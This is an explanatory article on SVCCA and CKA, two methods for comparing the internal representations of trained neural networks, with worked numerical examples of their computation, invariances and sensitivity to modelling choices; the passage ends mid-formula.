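# SVCCA and CKA: comparing the representations of trained neural networks, and how far the scores depend on modelling choices

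## What it means to compare the representations of two networks

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar two artificial neural networks are internally. Each method compares the networks' responses to the same set of inputs and produces a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method as a quick way to compare layers across networks and across stages of training. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) criticised SVCCA and proposed CKA, a statistic taken from earlier work in machine learning. Researchers now use both methods in machine learning and neuroscience, where the second "network" may be a set of brain recordings.

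### Neurons, layers and the activation matrix

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. Two activation functions are relevant here. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1.

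Training adjusts a network's weights, which usually start at random values, until the network does its task well. The random seed is the number that determines which values the computer draws. Changing the seed is about the smallest change an experimenter can make. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* describes an experiment in which the networks differ only in the seed of their starting weights.

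Comparing what two networks put out is fairly easy, because the outputs have an agreed meaning. If output 3 stands for "cat" in both, one can count how often they agree. The layers in between have no such labels. To study one of them, a researcher feeds in a set of inputs and writes down the response of every neuron to every input. The result is the activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Here is an invented one for a layer of two neurons and three pictures, after subtracting each neuron's average response (a step called centring):

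| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | −1 |
| Truck | −4 | 0 |

In this field, a layer's "representation" usually means just a table of its neurons' responses, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. Raghu and colleagues read the table by columns, treating a neuron as the list of its responses over the dataset and a layer as the set of all weighted sums of those lists. The table can also be read by rows, where each row is a picture's position in a space with one axis per neuron.

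### Why neuron 5 has no partner

Suppose that a second network, trained from another seed, responds to the cat with (1, 2), to the dog with (−1, 2) and to the truck with (0, −4). It has the same two columns as the first network, but in the opposite order. Comparing neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in the other makes the networks look unrelated, because the correlation between these neurons is zero, since 2×1 + 2×(−1) + (−4)×0 = 0.

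The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and random initialisation favours none of them, so there is no reason to expect neuron 5 in one network to correspond to neuron 5 in another. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses this symmetry to align the neurons of separately trained networks before merging them.

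*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tried to match the neurons of different networks one to one. It used four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and had almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in the first layer of one network, the researchers looked for the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features recur as single neurons while others have no single counterpart. Li and colleagues suggest this might happen because one network uses six neurons to cover a group of related features, such as those of human faces, while another uses five. Any one-to-one pairing then leaves one neuron unmatched, even if the two groups carry the same information. This problem motivates measures that compare whole layers at once.

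### Geometry and the Gram matrix

Reading by rows avoids the matching problem. In both networks, the cat and the dog lie 2 units apart, and the truck lies about 6.1 units from each. A layer's representational geometry is the arrangement of inputs as points in its activation space, described by distances and angles. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, hold that this arrangement defines the nature of a representation, because it determines which inputs a later stage can easily group together and which it can tell apart.

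The Gram matrix records the geometry in a table of similarities between inputs. To fill a cell, take the rows for two inputs, multiply them neuron by neuron and add up the products. For cat and dog this gives 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3. The whole table is:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 3 | −8 |
| Dog | 3 | 5 | −8 |
| Truck | −8 | −8 | 16 |

An entry is positive when two inputs move the layer away from its average response in broadly the same direction, and negative when they move it in opposing directions. The second network has the same Gram matrix. The matrix is three by three however many neurons the layer has, so we can compare a narrow layer with a wide one. If X is the activation matrix, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ.

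Neuroscientists were comparing tables of this sort well before CKA came into use for neural networks. Their matching problem was harder because a unit in a computer model has no natural counterpart among the cells or small volumes of tissue that a brain recording measures. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that avoids matching units, called *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA). It computes how differently a brain region responds to each pair of stimuli, does the same for the model, and then correlates the two tables. A common measure of difference is one minus the correlation between the two response patterns, which gives 0 for identical patterns and 2 for opposite ones. CKA is closely related to RSA. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), both methods in essence compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ, where Y is the other network's activation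 matrix.

### Principal components

The points in an activation space rarely spread evenly in all directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the inputs differ most. The next is the direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on down. In the three-picture example the squared responses add up to 24 along neuron 1 and to 2 along neuron 2. The first component therefore carries 24/26 of the variance, or 92%, and the second carries 8%. (Here the components happen to coincide with single neurons. In a real layer each is normally a mixture of many.)

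The large component separates the truck from the animals, but only the small one separates the cat from the dog. A direction with little variance may be noise or may hold a distinction that the task depends on, and its variance alone is not enough to tell which. SVCCA discards the smallest components before comparing the networks, while CKA keeps them all but gives the large ones more weight.

There is some evidence that the large components are not just a product of the random seed. Kornblith and colleagues plotted images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, along the first two components of one layer in two networks with the same architecture but different random starts. The images fell in similar places in both.

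### What should count as the same

Every similarity measure has invariances, which are changes to the representations that do not affect the score. Choosing them means deciding which differences between networks are irrelevant.

Invariance to uniform rescaling is the least contentious. Doubling every activation doubles all distances but leaves the angles and the relative positions of the inputs unchanged. Accepting this invariance means assuming that the overall strength of a layer's activity does not matter.

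Invariance to rotation is a stronger requirement. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, the cat moves to about (0.7, 2.1), the dog to (2.1, 0.7) and the truck to (−2.8, −2.8). Each neuron now responds to a mixture of what the two neurons responded to before, but the distances and the Gram matrix are unchanged. A measure with this invariance therefore ignores which neuron carries what. Rotations are orthogonal transformations, a class that also includes mirror images and reorderings, so a measure that is invariant to the whole class solves the neuron 5 problem. In support of this invariance, Kornblith and colleagues argue that if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations produces the same range of outcomes as training on the originals. The invariance is unsuitable when the axes have a meaning of their own, because rotation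 would destroy it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word representations with an axis that runs, say, from "dark" to "bright".

The main disagreement is over invertible linear changes, which are those that another linear step could undo. They include stretching some directions more than others. Multiplying neuron 2's activations by six moves the cat to (2, 6) and the dog to (2, −6), and leaves the truck at (−4, 0). The distance from cat to dog grows to 12, while the distance from cat to truck is about 8.5, so the truck is now the cat's nearest neighbour. But if the next layer's weights for neuron 2 are divided by six, the network's output does not change. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that is unaffected by such changes, and canonical correlation analysis, the core of SVCCA, has that property.

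Kornblith and colleagues object that stretching a representation can affect training even if it doesn't affect the finished output. In the simplest networks, those without a curved activation function, gradient descent (which trains a network by changing its weights in small steps to reduce error) makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so scale affects what the network learns. They also prove that a measure with full linear invariance gives the same result whatever a layer has learned, once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its responses to those inputs are linearly independent.

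In the three-picture example, each column adds up to zero after centring, so its first two entries determine the third. Weighted sums of any two columns that are not multiples of each other can therefore produce every possible centred column. A linear change could thus turn the example into any other layer with two such neurons, including one that puts the dog beside the truck and the cat far away. A measure that ignores linear changes would count all these layers as identical. CKA ignores only rotation and uniform rescaling, so it would distinguish them.

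Whether a comparison should ignore stretching depends on its purpose. Stretching does not affect what a following layer could extract with suitable weights, but it can completely change which inputs the layer places close together.

### Recurrent networks and maps of networks

Some of the most contested evidence comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of it in a list of activations called the state. At each step the network computes a new state from the old state and the current input, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In the simplest kind, the "vanilla" network, F is a weighted sum followed by ReLU or tanh. Gated architectures such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add units that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. For comparison, the state takes the place of a layer, and its responses to a set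 of test inputs fill the activation matrix.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of recurrent networks on tasks borrowed from neuroscience, such as remembering the last pulse received on each of three input channels. Comparing every pair of networks gave a table of SVCCA scores too large to read by eye, so they converted each score into a distance, one minus the average correlation, and used the distances to draw a map of the networks.

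Multidimensional scaling, which psychologists developed for people's judgements of similarity, turns the table of distances into a map. It places one point per network so that the distances between points match those in the table as closely as possible. If networks P and Q are 0.1 apart and both are 0.6 from network R, P and Q appear close together and R well away from them. Colouring the points by architecture or activation function makes any grouping visible. The map's axes have no meaning, and with many networks two dimensions can seldom reproduce every distance. A cluster shows that the score is high within a group, but not why.

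### The question in dispute

Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether networks trained separately learn the same features, and researchers still disagree about what would count as an answer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rise in one similarity score does not imply that representations are converging in every aspect of their geometry. For SVCCA and CKA, the disagreement is about what a high or low score is evidence of.

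One view, which goes back to Raghu and colleagues, is that the scores show what networks learn in common despite arbitrary differences between their neurons. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect instead that the scores may depend more on modelling choices, such as the architecture or the activation function, than on how well a network performs its task. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw scores mislead because wide and deep networks can look similar by chance, and that correcting for this makes comparisons trustworthy.

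## How SVCCA is computed

SVCCA reduces each of the two activation matrices to its largest principal components, then measures how closely weighted sums of one set can match weighted sums of the other. Both steps predate SVCCA. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, trace the second step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), to a 1936 paper by Hotelling. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, describe principal component analysis as the usual preparation for CCA when samples are scarce. Raghu and colleagues brought the combination to the layers of deep networks.

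### Three small layers

Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, gives the example of 50 images, for which each neuron's responses form a vector in a 50-dimensional space. A layer corresponds to all weighted sums of its neurons' vectors, so a layer with one neuron is a line through the origin. A layer with two neurons is a plane (unless one neuron's responses are a multiple of the other's), and a larger layer is a subspace of higher dimension. Comparing two layers means measuring the angles between their subspaces.

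A case with four inputs is small enough to work by hand. Take three patterns of response:

- u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4
- u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4
- u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which separates inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3

Each pattern adds up to zero and has length 1, and no two of them correlate. Now build three layers of two neurons each: X = [10u₁, u₂], Y = [10u₁, u₃] and Z = [u₁, 10u₂]. Their activations are:

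| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 | Z, neuron 1 | Z, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −5 |

Representations X and Y have the same strong pattern but different weak ones. X and Z have the same two patterns, but with their strengths swapped. Whether X is more like Y or Z depends on how much the strength of a pattern should count.

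### Step 1: keep the largest directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a centred activation matrix as X = USVᵀ. The columns of U are patterns over the inputs, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which give each pattern's strength. The columns of V are the principal components, which specify how much each neuron contributes to each pattern.

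The share of variance along component i is its squared singular value divided by the total:

sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

SVCCA keeps the smallest number of components whose shares of the variance add up to at least the truncation threshold, which Raghu and colleagues generally set at 99%. For X the singular values are 10 and 1, so the first component carries 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. This is just above the threshold, so SVCCA drops the second component. The same arithmetic applies to Y and Z, so after truncation X and Y each consist of u₁ alone, and Z consists of u₂ alone.

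### Step 2: find the canonical correlations

Call the truncated matrices X′ and Y′. CCA looks for a list of weights a for X′ and a list b for Y′ that make the two weighted sums correlate as highly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(X′a, Y′b), over all choices of a and b

The result, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. To get ρ₂, CCA repeats the search using only weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already used in the same layer. It continues until the smaller layer has no such sums left.

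The canonical correlations can be computed directly, without a search. Stretching or mixing the patterns within a layer does not change which weighted sums are available, up to scale, so the kept columns of U can stand in for the whole layer. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the canonical correlations are the singular values of UₓᵀUᵧ, the table of dot products between one layer's patterns and the other's. They are also the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces.

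The score is the mean of the correlations, where k is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept:

SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

Without truncation, X and Y have one pattern in common (ρ₁ = 1), while u₂ and u₃ do not correlate at all (ρ₂ = 0), so the mean is 0.5. X and Z span the same plane, so both correlations are 1. Truncation at 99% reverses the order, and a threshold of 99.5% restores it, because one component is then no longer enough:

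| Method | Directions kept per layer | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CCA | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA at 99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SVCCA at 99.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reversal is so complete because the example has only two directions, and one of them lies right at the cutoff. If SVCCA keeps a hundred directions from a layer, adding one more changes the mean far less. In general, SVCCA uses variance only to choose which directions to compare, so a direction with 60% of the variance and one with 0.1% count equally in the mean if both are kept.

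### Why two steps

An SVD describes each layer separately, so SVCCA uses CCA to match patterns in one network with patterns in another. Raghu and colleagues do not use CCA alone because it does not measure how many directions mattered in the original layer.

The SVCCA paper uses three subspaces to illustrate why an SVD is applied before CCA. A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are useful directions that A lacks. CCA alone finds 50 perfect correlations both between A and B and between A and C. An SVD beforehand would reduce B to about 50 dimensions and leave C with 200. However, this difference appears only in the number of directions kept, so it is lost if only the average correlation is reported. The average is 1 in both comparisons because it is taken over the 50 dimensions of the smaller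 subspace.

Another reason to truncate is that CCA is numerically sensitive to small disturbances when a layer's directions differ greatly in strength, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. In the example, a disturbance of size 1 would hardly alter X's strong pattern but could completely change its weak one, and plain CCA weights the two equally.

Truncation drops weak directions on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues support this assumption with experiments in which a few dozen directions were enough to preserve a network's accuracy. Song and colleagues warn that principal component analysis selects the directions that vary most within each data set, which may not be the ones the two data sets share. They simulated two 20-dimensional data sets with 30 samples each. The data sets shared three signals, and each also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping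 five components gave the best estimates. With fewer, the procedure lost some of the shared signals and underestimated the correlations, and with more it overestimated them.

Google's official SVCCA code, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), includes a tutorial that notebook.community reproduces as *Introduction*. The tutorial calls SVCCA a heuristic and warns that low-variance directions may matter in some settings, such as networks with activation functions that level off, like tanh. The assumption that these directions are unimportant therefore needs checking in a comparison of tanh and ReLU networks.

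### Variants under one name

The description above follows the definition in most later work, including the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. The main text of the original paper refers to 99% of the variance, but its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. By that rule, X's first component accounts for 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so a 99% threshold keeps both components and the scores go back to 0.5 and 1. The tutorial also computes "variance explained" from unsquared singular values.

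Papers also differ in what they divide the sum of the correlations by. The formula in Raghu and colleagues' main text uses the size of the smaller layer, while Kornblith and colleagues use the number of directions kept. For X and Y at 99%, with squared singular values, dividing by the layer size gives a score of 1/2, and dividing by the number of directions gives 1.

The official code differs again. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), it removes only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰ and then averages the correlations up to a default threshold of 0.98. The tutorial explains that the code takes the largest correlations until they make up 98% of the sum of all correlations. For X and Y, the first correlation makes up the whole sum, so the average is 1. For X and Z, the average is also 1. The default therefore gives different results from both plain CCA and SVCCA at 99%, and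 two researchers who each report "SVCCA" may have computed different quantities.

New variants still appear. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies SVCCA to language models and defines it with the usual 99% cut and the mean correlation, but its own measurements use a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations instead of the mean. The transformation stretches the upper end of the scale, so a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more to the score than a rise from 0.50 to 0.54.

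### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed reducing the influence of weak directions by weighting the correlations instead of making a hard cut. They had compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that those directions were probably noise, and that a plain mean underestimates similarity because it gives every direction equal weight.

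Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) weights each correlation by how much of the original layer its direction accounts for. Let hᵢ be the weighted sum of X's neurons that achieves ρᵢ, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the responses of neuron j. Then:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

For X and Y, the direction u₁ has weight 10 and correlation 1, while u₂ has weight 1 and correlation 0, so the PWCCA score is 10/11, or 0.91. This high score reflects that X and Y are nearly the same, as does the SVCCA score at 99%, but PWCCA needs no threshold. For X and Z, both correlations are 1, so the PWCCA score is 1 whatever the weights, the same as with plain CCA.

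PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come from only one of the two layers. For example, X and a fourth layer, W = [u₁, 10u₃], again have correlations of 1 and 0. The score is 10/11 with weights from X but 1/11 with weights from W, because the common pattern is strong in X and weak in W. Kornblith and colleagues also found that squaring both the dot products in the weights and the correlations turns PWCCA into the fraction of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. For X and Y, that fraction is 100/101.

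Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. Two layers shared between 20 and 199 signal dimensions, and the rest were independent noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed largely stable. The researchers deliberately made the noise weaker than the signal, which favours any method that relies on strong directions. They justify this choice by arguing that networks tolerate the removal of small weights, but the test does not cover cases where a weak direction carries information.

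The tutorial compares the methods on activations from the second hidden layers of two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 500 neurons per layer and 10,000 images. Plain CCA gives a score of 0.41, SVCCA with 20 directions gives 0.73 and PWCCA gives 0.72. On random matrices of the same size, the scores are 0.19, 0.04 and 0.19, respectively.

### When neurons are as numerous as inputs

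Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies to plain CCA. Suppose X and Y are activation matrices with n inputs and p ≥ n neurons, both of rank n (their n rows are linearly independent). Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third representation Z and any score s that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations.

The proof constructs a linear change that turns X into Y.

1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. Add p − n further rows, chosen so that all p rows are independent. The result, X⁺, is a square matrix with an inverse.
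2. Do the same with Y to get Y⁺.
3. Define A as the inverse of X⁺ multiplied by Y⁺. A is invertible because both of its factors are.
4. By construction X⁺A = Y⁺. The first n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
5. The score ignores invertible linear changes, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z). Since XA = Y, this equals s(Y, Z).

Centring lowers the requirement to n − 1 independent neurons, as in the three-picture example. In the four-input example, a faint third neuron in each layer is enough, with response 0.01u₃ in X and 0.01u₂ in Y. Both layers can then produce all three patterns, which together span every centred pattern over four inputs, so plain CCA rises from 0.5 to 1. PWCCA also gives 1, because it is a weighted average of correlations that all equal 1. Only one of the layers needs to be this wide, since every pattern in the other layer then has a perfect match.

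Ordinary layers can meet the condition. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position in an image. With 64 filters on a 32 × 32 grid, it produces 65,536 numbers per image, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange such a layer for SVCCA. When the two layers being compared occupy the same place in the same architecture, each position can count as a separate datapoint, which gives 64 neurons and 1,024 datapoints per image. For different layers, the positions do not correspond, so every filter at every position has to count as its own neuron. To make this second arrangement practical, they apply a Fourier transform to each filter's output, which splits one huge calculation into many small ones. The transform saves computing time but does not add any inputs, so the theorem still applies.

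### How far truncation helps

The theorem does not apply to SVCCA to the extent that SVCCA's first step breaks the invariance on which the proof depends. In the case with three neurons per layer, a 99.5% threshold removes the faint additions, and SVCCA still gives 0.5 for X and Y. However, this step also means that SVCCA no longer ignores all linear changes. For example, dividing X's first neuron by ten and multiplying its second by ten turns X into Z. The plain CCA score does not change, but SVCCA with a 99% threshold falls from 1 to 0. Kornblith and colleagues describe SVCCA as invariant to linear changes only if the retained subspace stays the same, and Klabunde and colleagues list only rotation, uniform rescaling and shifts among its invariances.

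Raghu and colleagues saw a mild form of this in trained networks. SVCCA scored a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each neuron separately, as almost identical to the layer before it. The match was not exact because the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

Truncation only partly avoids the problem in the theorem, because the effect sets in gradually. Two subspaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space containing them. Song and colleagues state that if CCA is applied to two data sets with m and n dimensions and M samples, where M is smaller than m + n, then at least m + n − M of the canonical correlations are exactly 1, whatever the data. After truncation, the same rule applies, with m and n now the numbers of directions kept. If two layers each keep 60 directions on 100 inputs, at least 20 of their 60 correlations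 are 1, so their SVCCA score cannot fall below one third even if they have nothing in common. To rule this out, the two layers together must keep no more directions than there are inputs. A variance threshold does not guarantee this, because a layer whose variance is spread evenly keeps nearly all of its directions.

The estimates can still be inaccurate when no matches are forced. Song and colleagues generated data with 20 dimensions on each side and only three real correlations. Even with 200 samples, the other 17 estimated correlations were so far above zero that nobody could have told by eye that only three were real. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the matched directions are also affected. When the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, the estimated directions do not converge to the true ones, and the error shrinks only as the ratio of samples to dimensions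 rises. The SVCCA tutorial recommends using five to ten times as many datapoints as neurons, along with a baseline from data that should show no similarity.

With that much data the theorem's condition no longer holds, so the case for ignoring linear changes has to be judged on other grounds. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) argues that measures that ignore linear transformations are the most natural choice from the standpoint of identifiability, the study of which properties of a model can be determined from its observable behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues' proof does not contradict this, since it shows only that such a measure needs more inputs than neurons. Their other objection, that scale affects training, still applies.

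## How CKA is computed and where it differs from SVCCA

Plain CCA ignores how strong a pattern is, and SVCCA uses strength only to decide which patterns to keep. CKA uses strength throughout because it compares the two layers' Gram matrices, where a strong pattern accounts for most of every entry and a weak one barely changes them. CKA can also be calculated by hand for the layers X = [10u₁, u₂], Y = [10u₁, u₃] and Z = [u₁, 10u₂] from the SVCCA example.

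### From activations to a score

Linear CKA takes four steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's average response.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply the two tables cell by cell and add up the products.
4. Normalise, so that the overall strength of each layer drops out.

The example layers need no centring, because each pattern already adds up to zero. In their Gram matrices, every row contains the same four numbers in a different order, so the row for input 1 is enough to show the pattern:

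| Layer | Input 1 with itself | With input 2 | With input 3 | With input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| Y | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 |
| Z | 25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 | −25.25 |

X and Y both place input 1 close to input 2 and far from the other two. Z places input 1 close to input 3. Multiplying input 1's rows for X and Y entry by entry and adding the products gives 2,500. The other three rows give the same, for a total of 10,000. For X and Z the total is 200, because the large products nearly cancel.

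Dividing the total by (n − 1)², where n is the number of inputs, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) as a way to test whether two sets of variables are independent. In the linear form used here, a value of zero means that no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other, though the layers could still have a nonlinear relationship.

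HSIC depends on scale: doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the values that each layer gets when compared with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. The total for each of the three layers with itself is 10,001, so CKA(X, Y) = 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, and CKA(X, Z) = 200/10,001, or about 0.02. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the matrices are the same up to a constant factor.

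The normalisation in CKA is optional. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) starts from the same inner product but uses the distance between the two centred matrices instead of the angle, so the result also depends on differences in their overall scale. The paper describes this measure as better behaved than CKA.

### Pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons

The calculation above compares pairs of inputs, but the same number comes from comparing pairs of neurons. Write Xᵢₐ for the response of neuron a to input i. Then an entry of K is Kᵢⱼ = Σₐ XᵢₐXⱼₐ, and an entry of L is Lᵢⱼ = Σ_b Yᵢ_bYⱼ_b. Multiplying the entries, adding over all i and j, and regrouping gives

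Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σₐ_b (Σᵢ XᵢₐYᵢ_b)²

The inner sum on the right is the dot product of neuron a in one layer with neuron b in the other. The formula for linear CKA can therefore also be written as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. For X and Y, the only nonzero dot product is 10u₁ · 10u₁ = 100, and its square is 10,000. For X and Z there are two dot products of 10, and their squares add up to 200.

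CKA needs no one-to-one matching of neurons because it compares every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. Computing it from these neuron pairs also takes less computation than using Gram matrices when a layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs. With 10,000 images and 500 neurons per layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while the table of neuron pairs has 250,000.

If each layer has just one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons, and CCA is the absolute value of that correlation. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.5 on CCA and 0.25 on CKA, so a CKA score of 0.25 is not evidence of less similarity than an SVCCA score of 0.5.

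### Origins, and the importance of centring

CKA was developed for kernel methods rather than for neural networks. A kernel is a function that returns a similarity for any two inputs. Some learning algorithms use the data only through these similarities, so choosing a good kernel matters. Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2001), in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, introduced alignment as a measure of how well two kernels agree, or how well a kernel suits a learning task. Their version did not centre the kernel matrices. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added centring and argued that it is essential.

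Cortes and colleagues give an example in which some points lie at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lie at (1, 0) with the label +1. Their kernel, the dot product plus one, separates the two groups perfectly. Its centred alignment with the labels is 1 whatever the sizes of the groups. Without centring, the alignment is 0.71 when the groups are the same size. They also measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy across different kernels on five data sets. On one data set, it was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without.

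The same problem would arise in network layers, whose neurons often have an average response well above zero. Suppose X and Z each gain a neuron that responds to every input with 10. These two neurons carry no information about the inputs, but they would raise the uncentred score from 0.02 to 0.94. Centring sets their responses to zero, so they no longer affect the score.

Statisticians had linear CKA much earlier. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) and Kornblith and colleagues both identify it with the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. Kornblith and colleagues also equate it with Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951.

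Centring also shows how CKA relates to RSA. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that a Gram matrix and a table of squared distances multiplied by −½ are identical once both are centred by row and column. Linear CKA therefore depends only on the distances between the inputs' representations. RSA gives the same score if it uses squared distances, centres the distance tables and compares them by cosine. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found that a common form of RSA that omits centring is mostly independent of CKA, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

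### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

Replacing the dot product with another kernel gives another version of CKA. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two identical responses and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations, so the score stays the same if all activations double, which it would not with a fixed σ. The score is still CKA(K, L), with K and L now computed from this kernel and centred.

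With a large bandwidth σ, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. When σ is much greater than the distances between examples, the exponential is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). Centring removes the 1 and turns the squared-distance term into a multiple of the centred linear Gram matrix. According to Alvarez, the difference between the two CKA scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The bandwidth has to be larger for the scores to converge when the greatest distance in the data is many times the median, as happens with outliers.

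With a small bandwidth, only near neighbours count as similar, so the score emphasises what Gröger and colleagues call local, nonlinear structure. In the example, each layer has distances of 1, 10 and about 10.05, with a median of 10:

| Bandwidth σ | Fraction of the median | RBF CKA for X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The last score is high because the bandwidth is too narrow. At σ = 0.5 even the nearest inputs have a similarity of only 0.14, so both tables have ones on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. Any two layers that give distinct responses to the inputs would score high at a small enough σ. Kornblith and colleagues used fractions from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they mainly report the linear one.

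### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Rewriting CKA in terms of each layer's patterns shows exactly how it differs from CCA. The singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ turns the Gram matrix into a sum over patterns:

XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ

Here λᵢ = sᵢ² is the squared strength of pattern uᵢ, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ be the patterns of Y and μⱼ their squared strengths. The inner product of the tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ is (uᵢ · vⱼ)², so

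CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼμⱼ²)

For comparison, the mean squared canonical correlation, a close relative of the plain CCA score, is

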